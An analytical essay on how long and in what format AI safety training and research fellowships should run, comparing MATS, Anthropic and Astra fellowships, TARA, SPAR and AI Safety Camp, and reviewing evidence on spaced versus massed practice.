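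MATS's autumn program lasted ten weeks. A twelve-week program with the same starting date would have ended on 18 December, before the holidays, and left a month before the winter cohort arrives instead of six and a half weeks. When MATS announced the program, it gave no reason for choosing ten weeks.

Shorter programs let an office host more fellows each year. For example, an office with 100 desks could host three 12-week cohorts a year, or 300 fellows, with 16 weeks left for breaks and preparation. A five-month program lasts nearly 22 weeks, so the same office could host only two cohorts a year, or 200 fellows.

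The shorter program reaches 50% more people but provides less research time. Its 300 fellows work 3,600 weeks in total, against about 4,330 for the 200 fellows on the longer program. The shorter program does more good overall only if each of its places is worth more than two-thirds of a place on the longer one, despite lasting only 55% as long. The case for it therefore depends on the early weeks of a fellowship being worth more than the later ones. That is plausible if most of the value comes from meeting a mentor, learning how research works and finding out whether one is good at it, but much less so if most of it comes from the finished paper.

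The example also assumes that desks limit the size of the program. In winter 2023-24, a lack of money kept MATS from admitting as many fellows as its mentors wanted. For winter 2024-25, 87 people applied to be MATS mentors and asked for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS expected to have only 80 places. Not all of the applicants would have been good mentors, but this suggests that MATS could have grown if it had found the space and money.

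Fellows who stay for extensions also need desks. MATS says that about 75% of its fellows continue for 6 to 12 months after the main program. If 225 of the 300 fellows in the example stayed for six months, they would need more than 110 extra desks year-round, more than the office had to begin with. The office can host three cohorts a year only if most continuing fellows work elsewhere, as they did in spring 2024, when 45% of the 36 extension fellows worked from a shared office in London, 11% from a different office in Berkeley, and the rest remotely.

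### More fellows with unfinished work

Critics can reply that 300 people with half-finished results may be worth less than 200 with complete ones, because a half-finished result adds little to the field and is hard to show to an employer. Almost all of the spring 2024 extension fellows who responded to MATS said that they had only just built momentum during the ten-week main program and were far from having publishable results. Only about half responded, and fellows who had already finished their projects had less reason to join the extension, but the winter 2026 publication count supports the same conclusion. MATS also estimates that its fellows spend about 60% of their total time there in the extension, so for most of them the main program is the first stage of a much longer fellowship.

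MATS would answer that it exists mainly to produce researchers. Rocket and colleagues expect most of its impact to come from a small number of exceptional people. If that's right, it makes sense to give many people a serious trial, because applications are a poor way to find the best ones. MATS (2026) analyzed three cohorts and found that applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in the ratings mentors later gave. Scores on a coding test helped people get in but had almost no relationship to how mentors rated their work. Mentors could rate only the people MATS had admitted, which makes any relationship harder to detect. Watching someone do research for twelve weeks should reveal far more than an application, and MATS can then give longer funding to the people who have done well.

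MATS turns down few of the people who apply for an extension, which weakens this answer. If nearly everyone who wants to continue can do so, MATS could offer most fellows a longer place from the start and lose little. The trial may still be useful to fellows, since those who find that research doesn't suit them can leave after three months without dropping out.

Fellows also benefit in ways that don't depend on finishing. In winter 2023-24, the median fellow ended the program knowing five more professionals they could ask for advice and five more potential collaborators. Mentorship was the most valuable part of the program, according to 38% of fellows, and half of the rest said it was their peers. A program with 300 places gives these benefits to 100 more people than one with 200.

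LASR avoids much of the problem by assigning several people to each project, so the work is more likely to be finished when the program ends. But 100 participants then produce only 25 to 33 papers, and an employer who reads one can't easily tell which authors had the ideas.

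## The case for five months or more

Supporters of longer programs think a fellowship of ten to thirteen weeks ends just as the research gets going. A newcomer first has to learn the tools, read earlier work, get to know a mentor and settle on a question. This takes about as long in a short program as in a long one, so the extra weeks in a longer program can go to research.

If getting oriented takes six weeks, a 12-week program leaves six weeks for research and a five-month program leaves nearly 16. The longer program is 1.8 times as long but provides 2.6 times as much research time. In the earlier example of an office with 100 desks, three 12-week cohorts would do 1,800 weeks of research a year, and two five-month cohorts would do about 3,100. The six weeks are only an assumption. If people need two weeks, the gap is smaller, with totals of 3,000 and about 3,900 weeks.

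Supporters also argue that fellows learn to work independently only late in a program. A newcomer who spends three months on a mentor's idea, with a weekly meeting to correct mistakes, hasn't yet had to run a project. When MATS invited applications for its seventh round, it said it expected fellows to work with high autonomy by the extension.

### MATS's four-month extension in 2024

The most detailed evidence comes from the extension to MATS's ten-week winter 2023-24 program. It ran from 1 April to 25 July 2024 with 36 fellows. Including the main program, they had nearly 27 weeks of full-time research. MATS held fewer events during the extension, and mentors usually met fellows less often. Research managers, who are MATS staff, helped fellows plan their work and keep to a schedule. MATS received 16 responses to a survey near the end and heard from 18 fellows about five months later.

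The respondents remembered the main program as a "melting pot of ideas" in which they learned how people in the field talk and think, and began a project, but nearly all of them had only just built momentum by week ten. They finished their experiments and wrote papers in the extension. Sara Price, a fellow who now leads a team at Anthropic, called the extension the most valuable part of MATS because it left more time to explore independently and to work with people in other groups.

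MATS reports that about 75% of the extension fellows published their research in some form, counting blog posts and code as well as papers. It also gives a figure of 57% for peer-reviewed work, but describes this in one place as a share of the fellows who published, which would be about 43% of all the fellows, and in another as a share of the whole cohort. MATS doesn't make clear whether these percentages cover all 36 fellows or only those who responded.

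Some of these papers may have taken less than 27 weeks. The NeurIPS deadline came about seven weeks into the extension, and the deadline for an interpretability workshop came a week later. MATS says that such deadlines tended to shape fellows' plans. Fellows who submitted a finished paper to NeurIPS had worked for about 17 weeks, including the main program. Their papers would be better evidence for a program of four or five months than for one of six, but MATS doesn't say how many of the papers went to NeurIPS.

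The extra months didn't satisfy everyone. Fellows split evenly among those who fell short of their output goals, those who met them and those who exceeded them. Some felt isolated and missed the energy of the main program. Some also asked MATS for soft deadlines and more regular exchanges with other fellows, so they wanted back part of the structure that the extension had removed.

Five months after the extension, 11 of the 18 people in the follow-up were working full-time on AI safety, and four more were doing some work related to it. The other three were unemployed, even though MATS counted any paid position in a company, university or other program as employment. MATS called these cases a partial failure to prepare fellows for life after the program. Half of the cohort didn't respond, so between 3 and 21 of the 36 fellows could have been unemployed. MATS also found no clear case of a fellow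 who had planned to join a frontier lab (a company developing the most advanced AI) and then did so. Six of the 18 were doing independent research and were independent in the sense that MATS wanted, but many fellows who considered that path had worried about how long the funding would last.

### Why the extension's results don't prove that longer is better

MATS accepted 36 of the 50 people who applied for the extension. It looked for a mentor's endorsement, outside funding and a strong research plan. People who have all three are likely to publish whether or not they get a place. In the same winter cohort, 54% of the fellows who left after the main program had published a paper by May 2026. The difference between that and the extension's 75% may not be due to the extra four months, because the groups were different from the start. The 75% also includes blog posts, which the 54% leaves out.

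The 14 applicants whom MATS turned down, especially those who only just missed a place, would make a better comparison group, but MATS didn't report what happened to them. Even that comparison would be flawed, because an applicant without outside funding might have stopped doing research for lack of money, not for lack of a program.

The finding that ten weeks was too short for many projects is better supported, because fellows and mentors can see when a project is unfinished. A group of Anthropic mentors in MATS's autumn 2026 program tells applicants that fellows often receive funding and mentorship afterwards to complete their research, usually leading to a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author. These mentors choose projects that they expect to last longer than the main program. Nobody has shown that fellows would have done better with a long fellowship from the start than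 with a short one followed by an extension.

### Twelve to 24 months for new research directions

Ryan Kidd of MATS thinks some people need much longer. *Why I funded PIBBSS* explains Kidd's $25,000 donation to PIBBSS, a program that helps academics from other fields apply their skills to AI safety. The argument depends on the difference between "iterators", who advance an existing line of research by running experiments and improving on the results, and "connectors", who link exploratory theory to experiments and sometimes start a new line of research.

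Kidd says Connectors often take years to develop and ideally need a program of 12 to 24 months. Few employers look for them, but the handful of Connectors who succeed have an outsized influence on the field. Kidd considers MATS, which then offered ten weeks plus an optional four months, far from the ideal place to train them.

Length was only one of Kidd's reasons. MATS also chose fellows to fit mentors' existing interests rather than for their original ideas, and it mostly taught scientific and engineering skills, with less attention to coming up with ideas or finding gaps in the field. A two-year MATS with the same selection and teaching might therefore produce more experienced Iterators but few additional Connectors. Kidd also offers no data for the estimate of 12 to 24 months. The estimate is the judgment of someone who has watched many researchers develop, and who was arguing for another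 organization to be funded.

Time alone may not be enough. Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS, replied that the program's first two years had produced less concrete research than Ammann wanted. Ammann had seen intriguing theoretical ideas come to nothing because no experiment forced researchers to make them precise. A researcher in that position could spend 24 months working in the wrong direction.

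MATS has since created a program in Kidd's range, a salaried Residency of 6 to 24 months for up to 30 researchers a year, announced in August 2026. MATS said it chose this length because problems such as overseeing AI systems whose work humans can no longer review often take years of concentrated effort, and because residents should be able to take risks without fearing an unconventional outcome. A researcher with three months might reasonably avoid an idea that has a one-in-five chance of working, while one with two years has time to try another if the first fails.

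MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation* describes the Residency's three tracks. Bridge is for experienced people moving into AI safety from other fields, Anchor is for independent researchers who want one or two years as staff, and Incubation is for people founding a new research agenda. About every 12 weeks, residents in all three tracks submit evidence of their work and objectives for the next block to a review panel set up by MATS. Applicants for Incubation must also submit a 90-day plan that states when they would stop or change direction. These checks are a sensible answer to Ammann's worry, although a panel that wants to see progress every 12 weeks could discourage residents from taking some of the risks the Residency is meant to allow.

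The Residency is for people with a substantial body of work, and MATS says the Bridge track assumes an existing research record. So the strongest argument for a year or two applies to people who already know how to do research, and it isn't a reason for a recent graduate to start with a program that long.

### How organizers have changed their programs

Organizers see many projects succeed and fail, so a change in program length can show what they have learned. Since 2024, three organizations have changed the length of their programs, in different directions.

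| Program | Earlier length | Later length |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows | 6 months (first cohort, 2025) | 4 months, with a possible extension |
| Astra | about 3 months, plus a 3-month extension (January 2026) | 5 months (from September 2026) |
| MATS extension | 4 months (2024) | 6 months, with the option to apply for 6 more |

Anthropic planned its first cohort for 10 to 15 fellows, starting in March 2025, and aimed for each to be first or joint first author of a paper within six months. By 2026, the program lasted four months and its stated goal was a public output, such as a paper submission. Anthropic has not explained the change. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) reports that the program was so successful that the company now runs four-month cohorts several times a year. That might explain why there are more cohorts, but not why each is shorter. The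 change does show that Anthropic considers a four-month program worth offering.

Anthropic's impressive results mostly can't be used to defend the shorter program. In its call for the May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic said over 80% of fellows in "previous cohorts" had produced papers. Rumage attributes that rate to the first cohort, which lasted six months. A later notice from the University of Chicago attributes it to "one of our earlier cohorts". If Rumage is right, the figure describes about a dozen people on the longer program, and there is no published rate for fellows on the four-month program.

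The hiring figures have a similar problem, because none of them separates six-month fellows from four-month ones. Anthropic reported that over 40% of its first cohort joined the company full-time. Its later call says that over 40% of fellows in previous cohorts received a full-time offer, and Rumage gives a range of 25% to 50% across cohorts. Fellows were also highly selected. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic accepts about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants. A fellow who receives an offer can presumably also continue related work as an employee, so a four-month limit is less of a problem than it would be at a program that doesn't hire.

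Astra, by contrast, now promises fellows more time. Constellation advertised the January 2026 cohort as lasting three to six months, because only some of that time was part of the main program. Constellation says the next cohort will be a single five-month program, running from September 2026 to February 2027. The maximum stay is a month shorter, but fellows no longer have to wonder halfway through whether they can stay for the rest, so they can choose a five-month project on the first day.

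In announcing a strategy and governance stream for the new program, Constellation says employers often find that graduates of established AI safety programs lack strategic thinking and initiative. It wants fellows to understand the field well enough to take on a problem from start to finish, including persuading other people to act on the solution. It expects fellows to gain more from five months immersed in its research center than from doing the same work elsewhere. That supports hosting fellows at the center, but Constellation doesn't explain why five months there would be better than three or six.

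The best example for longer programs comes from Astra's first cohort, in which Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean worked with Daniel Kokotajlo on a scenario of how AI might develop. They began the scenario, which became *AI 2027*, during the program and finished it afterward. This shows that a fellowship can start important work, even if the work isn't finished by the time the program ends. The figure of over 80% in full-time safety jobs also comes from that first cohort, not from the five-month program, whose first fellows are still in Berkeley.

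MATS has kept its main program short but lengthened the extensions that follow it. For its winter 2026 cohort, it offered extensions of four to six months. The default is now six months, and fellows can apply later for another six. MATS also funds the extensions itself, whereas fellows in 2024 generally had to find outside funding. A 12-week program followed by both extensions lasts about 15 months. MATS therefore agrees with much of the case for longer programs, but it has kept the initial three months as a trial.

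Anthropic's newest program, the Anthropic Residency, took applications until 22 November 2026. It is for professors, technical founders and senior engineers who want to move into AI research. They can ask for six weeks, three months or six months, and some of that time is set aside for self-study.

### Fellows who do a second fellowship

People who find three months too short may do another fellowship. One analyst checked the profiles of 647 current and former participants in nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI and ERA. Of these, 72 (11.1%) had done another fellowship afterwards and 80 (12.4%) had done one before, with a few people in both groups.

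The analyst thought that doing two programs didn't seem very efficient. All nine are supposed to be advanced enough to lead straight to a job, so a person who needs two has in some sense repeated the last step before employment. The second program also brings a new mentor, a new application and probably a new project. Someone who does two 12-week fellowships and spends six weeks getting oriented in each has 12 weeks left for research, compared with 18 in a single 24-week program.

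A reader replied that the figure looked fine. If a fellowship provides money and mentorship while someone changes career, some people will need about three months of it, others about six, and some will never make the change. A second fellowship gives more time to those who need it without committing everyone else to a longer program. For 100 fellows, lengthening a 12-week program to five months would add about 970 weeks of funded work, while a second 12-week fellowship for 11 of them would add 132 weeks.

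The order in which people do these programs fits the reader's view fairly well. Of 84 people from ERA, 17 did another fellowship afterwards and 8 had done one before. Of 218 people from MATS, 15 did another afterwards and 33 had done one before. People seem to treat ERA as an earlier step and MATS as a later one, which is also how one applicant described them. Constellation deliberately builds on this sequence in Astra's strategy and governance stream, for which it seeks out alumni of MATS and of programs such as ERA.

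Still, 11.1% probably understates how many people want more time. The dataset includes people who were still in their first fellowship, and it doesn't count those who applied for a second and were rejected. MATS fellows can also stay on without joining another program, and about three-quarters do. This suggests that three months isn't enough for most people, though a funded place with a familiar mentor would appeal even to someone who was ready to leave.

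## The case for part-time programs spread over months

A full-time program of any length shuts out people who can't leave a job, a degree or a family. An engineer in Melbourne who wants to attend ARENA has to fly to London for up to five weeks. Supporters of part-time programs think AI safety loses capable people this way. The organization behind TARA interviewed 21 promising technical people in Australia and New Zealand about what was holding them back, and Kyriacos expected a Saturday course to address five of their ten biggest obstacles. Ryan Kidd of MATS paid for TARA's entire first round after students and software engineers at Australian conferences convinced him that some people wanted ARENA's training but couldn't take a month off.

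A part-time program also lets people find out whether they like research without quitting their jobs. If they dislike a project that takes ten hours a week, they have lost some evenings and weekends but don't have to look for another job. One organizer of AI Safety Camp says that its part-time, online format lets in people with jobs who want to try safety research on the side, including software engineers and established academics.

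The slower pace also gives people time to absorb what they learn. A bootcamp participant who doesn't finish Tuesday's exercises gets new ones on Wednesday. People at ARENA 8.0 complained mainly about this pace. In a Saturday course, the same person has a week to finish the exercises or reread the explanation. The extra time helps even if the experiments on spacing out practice don't apply to this kind of learning.

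### TARA's first cohort

TARA's first cohort met in Sydney and Melbourne on the 14 Saturdays from 1 March to 31 May 2025. According to TARA, 45% of the participants were full-time professionals. The cohort also included students and academic machine learning researchers.

Each Saturday began with an hour-long lecture, after which participants worked through ARENA's exercises in pairs. One teaching assistant supported both cities remotely. The first three weeks covered the basics of neural networks, the next five covered transformers and interpretability, and three more covered evaluations. Participants also studied at home for about three and a half hours a week until the last three weeks, which they spent on a project.

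Each person paid a bond of A$150. Those who attended enough Saturdays and completed a project got back A$165.

TARA left out ARENA's chapter on reinforcement learning because the full curriculum would have taken 25 Saturdays. Several participants said they had wanted the chapter. TARA also paired participants with someone new every week so that they would meet each other and see different ways of working, but some felt that differences in skill held them back.

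For their projects, some participants added tests to a public collection of AI evaluations, and another studied a chess-playing model by intervening on its internal states. When TARA reported on the course that September, one participant was turning a project into a paper on removing knowledge of bioweapons from language models, and three had found part-time safety roles through their project work.

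Kyriacos set targets before the course began, which makes the results easier to judge. The first was an 80% completion rate, which TARA beat when 19 of the 21 participants finished. The second was for more than a quarter of the projects to be good enough to publish, which would mean at least five if each finisher had a separate project. Two had led to published research by the six-month follow-up, though others may have been good enough or may have been published later. The third was for over half of participants to move into AI safety roles within a year. At six months, 29% had done so, and 29% had won places in further programs such as SPAR and LASR Labs. The later figure of 60% combines both groups, so it doesn't show whether TARA met this target.

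Of the 19 finishers, 15 (79%) were more motivated to work in AI safety than before, although TARA's announcement for 2026 gives the figure as 89%. One was less motivated, mainly because the curriculum was difficult. If part-time programs are meant to let people test their interest at low risk, this is a useful result too, because that person found out without giving up a job.

Of the 19 respondents, seven (37%) thought 14 weeks was about right, seven (37%) thought it was a little too long, and five (26%) a little too short. TARA concluded that 14 weeks was a good length. The answers do balance out, but 12 of the 19 would have preferred a different length, compared with 6 of 26 at ARENA 8.0. Participants' circumstances may have varied so much that no single length would have suited most of them. The survey also didn't include the two people who dropped out, who may have been more likely to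 find the course too long.

On average, TARA participants estimated that they had a 42% chance of finishing ARENA's curriculum alone, and nine of the 19 estimated 30% or less. By these estimates, about eight would have finished it without TARA. The question covered the whole curriculum, including the chapter that TARA skipped, so their chance of finishing only what TARA taught was presumably higher. Still, the answers suggest that many people need a fixed time and a partner in the room more than they need a full-time program.

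### What TARA costs and how it has grown

TARA's first round cost A$18,880, or A$899 (roughly £430) per participant. ARENA 4.0, which also paid for travel and accommodation, cost about £7,450 per participant. Each additional TARA participant would have cost about A$382 until the program needed a second teaching assistant.

These figures understate the cost because TARA's organizers either volunteered or drew their pay from other grants, as TARA explained in reply to a reader. TARA expects the format to remain 5 to 15 times cheaper than in-person fellowships while keeping at least 70% of the quality. If both estimates are right, a dollar spent on TARA buys at least 3.5 times as much training as a dollar spent on an in-person fellowship. But the 70% is the organizers' own judgment. TARA's and ARENA's participants didn't take the same test, and the two programs' surveys used different questions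 about skill.

TARA has grown quickly since then. Before its first round of 2026, Kyriacos (2026) reported in *Yanni Kyriacos's Quick takes* that TARA had accepted about 75 participants across Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane, Manila, Tokyo and Singapore, with nine places still open. Broeren named twelve target cities for the second round, including Delhi, Taipei and Auckland. TARA now runs twice a year. The event page for *Getting into AI Safety*, a talk by Kyriacos, lists 2 to 7 hours of study a week on top of the Saturdays. Reinforcement learning is back on the list of topics, but the course still lasts 14 weeks, so TARA must be covering it quickly or spending less time on something else.

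Teaching is a large part of the cost. For the second round of 2026, TARA offered teachers A$80 an hour for about 13 hours a week, or around A$14,600 per teacher over 14 weeks. If each teacher has about 26 participants, as TARA planned for the previous round, teaching costs about A$560 per participant, excluding food, computing and an organizer's salary.

### Part-time research at SPAR

SPAR and AI Safety Camp skip the curriculum and start people on research right away. At SPAR, mentors propose the projects and choose their mentees. SPAR doesn't require research experience, and many successful mentees have had none.

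SPAR has grown much faster than the residential programs. According to SPAR (2025), more than 160 researchers took part in spring 2025. *Head of SPAR*, a job advertisement from Kairos, the nonprofit that runs the program, lists over 400 mentees per round from over 2,000 applicants. That is about one applicant in five, compared with about one in twenty at ARENA 8.0. Kairos has since said it expects well over 500 mentees in the current round.

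SPAR needs no desks or housing, and mentors provide most of the supervision. Kairos, which runs SPAR, had only three staff in January 2026. In 2025, SPAR estimated that mentors would spend 2 to 10 hours a week on the program, and neither mentors nor mentees were guaranteed pay. Kairos is considering paying stipends to both groups and managing the research more closely. These changes would make SPAR more expensive and more like a full-time fellowship.

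The program also produces a lot of work. SPAR's Demo Day in December 2025 featured more than 90 projects, and work from earlier rounds had appeared at the leading machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML. SPAR doesn't say how many papers were accepted, though, and with dozens of projects in every round, it could make this claim with only a handful. Some of the papers took longer than one three-month round, because many teams keep working together after it ends.

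### AI Safety Camp and Arb Research's estimate

AI Safety Camp accepts less experienced project leads than most fellowships would, and some are learning to lead a project while their team learns to do research. When raising money for its 11th edition, AI Safety Camp said $70,000, plus about $21,000 left over from earlier camps, would pay for three organizers and 35 projects. With $300,000, it said, it could also offer stipends of $1,000 to team members and $1,500 to project leads who said the money would help.

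The camp's best results come from a few projects. It lists 11 that went on to receive grants totaling about $1.4 million, with almost two-thirds going to just two projects. One alumnus, Ariel Gil, now works at AI Standards Lab, which began as a camp project. Gil guesses that getting a full-time job in the field would have taken at least another year without the camp.

The camp chose these success stories itself. In 2024, Arb Research tried to estimate the camp's effect on a typical group of participants. The camp commissioned the work, and two of Arb's directors had attended the camp, but the lead evaluator had no connection to it.

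Arb looked up 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, which all ran online and were long enough ago to see what people did next. Twenty-one of them had published nothing before the camp but had since published something on AI, not counting the camp project and any work that followed from it. Arb then removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people (7.9% of the 101) who had plausibly changed careers because of the camp. From this, Arb estimated with 70% confidence that 5% to 10% of participants in a similar camp would become AI safety researchers when they otherwise wouldn't have.

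Arb also ran a survey, but its results are less certain. Four of the 24 respondents (17%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start safety research. If nobody else among the 249 people Arb counted would have said the same, the share falls to 1.6%.

The estimate of 5% to 10% is based on only eight people out of 101, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 4% to 15%. Arb also had to judge from people's publication records whether the camp had changed their careers, and some of the eight might have entered the field without it. But counting publications misses anyone who became an engineer, worked on policy or founded an organization. Newcomers also have many more programs to choose from now than they did then, so a camp today may make less difference to each person.

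Even if the estimate is right, fewer than 10% of participants became researchers because of the camp. That would be a poor result for a program that asked people to give up half a year's work, but it is more acceptable for one that takes ten hours a week. At the current 140 hours per person, 100 participants would put in 14,000 hours, or 1,400 to 2,800 hours for each new researcher. Arb estimated that the camp spent roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. Long-Term Future Fund grants for building skills cost about $53,000 a year, but Arb cautioned that they often go to people at a later stage, so the two aren't direct alternatives.

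### Programs that mix formats

The Finnish Alignment Engineering Bootcamp, held in summer 2025, had five weeks of remote study using ARENA's curriculum, followed by a week of in-person project work in Helsinki. About half the participants studied full-time and covered all the material. The rest studied part-time, and the teacher met with each of them to choose the parts that would help them most. The teacher had hesitated to allow part-time study because the material is demanding, but afterward thought it was clearly the right decision, since the program would otherwise have lost very talented people.

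Studying remotely was harder than studying part-time. The organizers encouraged pair programming and offered to match partners, but participants did it only a few times. They lived up to 16 time zones apart, worked at different speeds and hadn't got to know each other at the start. Several became very stressed, and the teacher sometimes reduced their workload so that they wouldn't quit. By the organizers' count, about half of the 12 participants were active in AI safety soon afterward, some part-time.

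The Sydney AI Safety Fellowship schedules its in-person work around the Australian summer. Its 2026 program was to last ten weeks, with preparatory calls before the main part and follow-up support after it. During the seven main weeks, from 10 January to 1 March, fellows had to attend every Saturday and could also come in on one weekday. The schedule totals 13 to 18 hours a week, including lunch and 5 to 10 hours on a project. The fellowship doesn't pay stipends, so it suits people with a job or savings, or students on their summer break.

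The organizers had run the fellowship twice before. The first time, five fellows met in person, and three of them now work in AI safety. The second time it was online, and the organizers thought it was much less effective, although several of those participants also work in the field now. Their impression comes from two small groups, but it fits with what happened in Finland. TARA's Saturdays may work well mainly because participants meet in person.

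### Dropout

The longer a program runs, the more likely a new job, an illness or a work deadline is to interrupt it. The organizers in Finland planned for losing up to a third of their participants, a rate that people who had run similar programs called respectable.

TARA's completion rate was 90% (19 of 21), compared with 96% (26 of 27) at ARENA 8.0. That difference is too small to mean much, because TARA would have reached 95% if one more person had finished. The programs may also have different completion requirements. Someone could miss four of TARA's Saturdays and still complete the course, which makes it easier to combine with a job.

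Completion rates also leave out people who drop out before the first day. About a fifth of those selected for ARENA's last four rounds never attended. A full-time program can lose people when they try to arrange time off, while a part-time one may lose them later, when work gets busy. TARA may therefore keep a larger share of the people it selects than ARENA does, although TARA's count of 21 could also leave out people who turned down a place.

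The bond may have helped by putting off people who doubted that they would finish, or by keeping people coming once they had paid, but TARA has no cohort without a bond to compare with the first one. AI Safety Camp instead pays stipends, which it describes as a way to get people to commit. Neither program has shown that a 90% rate will hold in larger rounds. TARA went from two cities to six in a year, and the organizers can't know 75 people as well as they knew 21.

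### Lost momentum

A person who returns to a problem after several days has to remember what they were doing. If that takes half an hour, it uses a quarter of a two-hour evening session but only a sixteenth of an eight-hour day. Two people who each work ten hours a week can therefore get different amounts done, depending on how they divide the time.

One member of an AI Safety Camp team found it difficult to do this sort of project part-time. A critic had compared the team's output unfavorably with one of the critic's own posts, which took nine person-weeks, and guessed that the team had spent 24. The team member, who worked about 10 hours a week, estimated the total at 12 to 15 full-time weeks and pointed out that the team were beginners who spent much of that time learning about the subject. The same critic found only two recent papers on the camp's list, neither of them at a top conference.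 One of the camp's organizers answered that the camp helps people learn by doing and test whether research suits them, and doesn't try to get their work into selective venues.

Programs in other fields also struggle to keep participants committed over many months. *Apprentice Program Retrospection* (Cahyawijaya) describes a program that paired early-career researchers in Southeast Asia with mentors in 2024 and 2025 to work on AI for the region's languages. Participants published papers and a dataset, but their commitment was uneven and the program lost momentum over its long timeline. The organizers responded by adding milestones in the middle and at the end.

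SPAR required a midterm and a final report in 2025. TARA puts most of its hours into one long day, which reduces the time people lose getting started, and its organizers have considered adding group study sessions during the week. These measures are reasonable for a course, where the next exercise is already set. They help less with research, because people can still forget between weekly sessions why an experiment looked promising.

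### A late start on projects

TARA's participants began their projects in mid-May, the twelfth week of the program. Someone who started ARENA's five-week program on the same day in March would have finished a capstone by early April. A commenter on ARENA's curriculum warns that people who cover one day of material per week could spend about half a year on it before starting a project, and argues that projects open up more opportunities than working through the content does.

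TARA avoided the worst of this by cutting material, and it could cut more. People who already program well can skip the course and apply to SPAR or AI Safety Camp, where they start a project almost immediately. ARENA's capstone comes earlier, but people who can't take five weeks off can't attend ARENA.

But progress through part-time programs is slow. A person who takes TARA's course and then spends 10 hours a week on a SPAR project needs 27 weeks, not counting the gap between the two programs, to do about 270 hours of work. A full-time participant could do the same hours in seven weeks. Someone who is happy in their job and still unsure about AI safety may not mind the wait, but it is a much greater drawback for someone who has already decided to change careers and could afford to leave their job.

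## Whether skills learned quickly last

An ARENA participant covers in a day roughly what a TARA participant covers in a week. Supporters of spread-out courses think the TARA participant will remember more. Supporters of bootcamps can answer that five weeks of daily practice isn't cramming, and that many participants will use their skills before they have time to forget them. Neither ARENA nor TARA has published a test of its graduates' skills months later, so the evidence comes mostly from memory experiments, surgical training and university courses.

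### Massed and spaced practice

People can pack their practice hours close together (massed practice) or spread the same hours over sessions with gaps between them (spaced practice). For example, someone with eight hours to learn reinforcement learning could spend one long day on it or two hours on each of four Saturdays.

Someone who learns the material in one long day may do very well on a test that evening because they wrote similar code an hour earlier. Their score doesn't show how much they will remember later. Someone who studies every Saturday forgets some of the material each week and has to recall it before going on. Recalling something after a gap helps fix it in memory, though progress can feel slow. The two learners may do equally well on the last day but very differently six months later.

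Learners often don't notice when intensive teaching works less well. Feldon, Jeong and colleagues (2017), in *Null effects of boot camps and short-format training for PhD students*, cite research in which people tended to think massed teaching was more effective even though their test results showed the opposite. They write that learners "conflate the intensity of the experience with its effectiveness". ARENA (2026) quotes a participant who built the language model GPT-2 from scratch in a day and felt they had "learned months of work in just a few hours". That may be accurate, but participants can't tell on the day how much they will still be able to do at the end of the year.

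The largest body of evidence on spacing concerns memory for words and facts. *Distributed Practice in Verbal Recall Tasks* (Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues, 2006) combined 317 experiments in which people studied material such as word pairs, lists or paragraphs and later tried to recall it. In 271 comparisons with equal study time, people recalled an average of 47.3% after spaced study and 36.7% after massed study. Spacing failed to help in only 12 of these comparisons.

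| Time between study and test | Comparisons | Recall after massed study | Recall after spaced study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 105 | 41.2% | 50.1% |
| 1 to 10 minutes | 124 | 33.8% | 44.8% |
| 10 minutes to 1 day | 11 | 40.6% | 47.9% |
| 1 day | 15 | 32.9% | 43.0% |
| 2 to 7 days | 9 | 31.1% | 45.4% |
| 8 to 30 days | 6 | 32.8% | 62.2% |
| 31 days or more | 1 | 17.0% | 39.0% |

Almost nine in ten of these comparisons tested people within a day, and only one, with 43 participants, waited longer than a month. The benefit looks largest after long delays, but very few comparisons used them.

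The definition of massed study matters even more here, because Cepeda and colleagues counted study as massed only if less than a second separated one look at an item from the next. By that standard, a bootcamp participant who writes one training loop in the morning and another in the afternoon is already spacing their practice. The table therefore shows that some spacing is much better than none, but that doesn't help anyone choose between a bootcamp and a Saturday course.

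Cepeda and colleagues found that the best gap between sessions gets longer as the time until the test gets longer. For anyone who wants to keep a skill for years, this favors the Saturday course, with its week-long gaps, over a course with gaps of a day. But their figures for long delays are weak. When the test came at least 30 days later, lengthening the gap by about a day raised recall by an average of 6.5 percentage points, and lengthening it by 2 to 28 days raised it by 9.0, a difference that chance could easily explain. Lengthening the gap by one to three months didn't help.

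Building an AI agent is also very different from recalling a list of words. In an earlier review that Cepeda and colleagues summarize, spacing helped in over 80% of studies of verbal information and of motor skills, such as tracing a shape in a mirror. It helped in only a third of studies of intellectual skills, such as arithmetic, and made no difference in half of them. Another review found that spacing helped most with simple tasks. Both results weaken the case for Saturday courses, since ARENA mostly teaches complex intellectual skills.

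### One day or four weeks of surgical training

Surgical training is closer to a bootcamp, because trainees carry out a procedure and experts can judge the result. Moulton, Dubrowski and colleagues (2006), in *Teaching Surgical Skills*, randomly assigned 38 junior surgeons to two schedules for learning to join tiny blood vessels under a microscope. Nineteen took four sessions in one day, and the other 19 took the same sessions a week apart. Each group had 330 minutes of training, including 155 of hands-on practice.

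At the end of the fourth session, both groups stitched a piece of synthetic tissue, and their performance did not differ significantly on any measure. About four weeks later, both groups were still better than before the training, but the weekly group now worked faster than the other group, made fewer hand movements and got higher overall ratings from experts who didn't know which schedule each surgeon had followed.

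The surgeons then joined a blood vessel in a live, anesthetized rat, which almost none of them had done before. The weekly group did better on every expert rating. Three people in the one-day group and none in the weekly group tore the vessel beyond repair, but with 19 people in each group, this difference could be due to chance. The groups didn't differ in speed on the rat, or in whether blood flowed through the repaired vessel.

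This trial is the best evidence that a test on the last day can miss a real difference. If Moulton and colleagues had tested only then, they would have concluded that the one-day course was just as good and much easier to arrange. They gave both groups the same delay between the last session and the final test, so the weekly group's better result didn't come from more recent practice.

But the one-day course packed its practice much closer together than any AI safety bootcamp does. Its participants couldn't sleep between sessions and return to a problem the next morning. Gerald Fried, a surgeon who commented on the trial when Moulton's team presented it, also noted that the benefit of spacing wasn't quite as great as one might hope.

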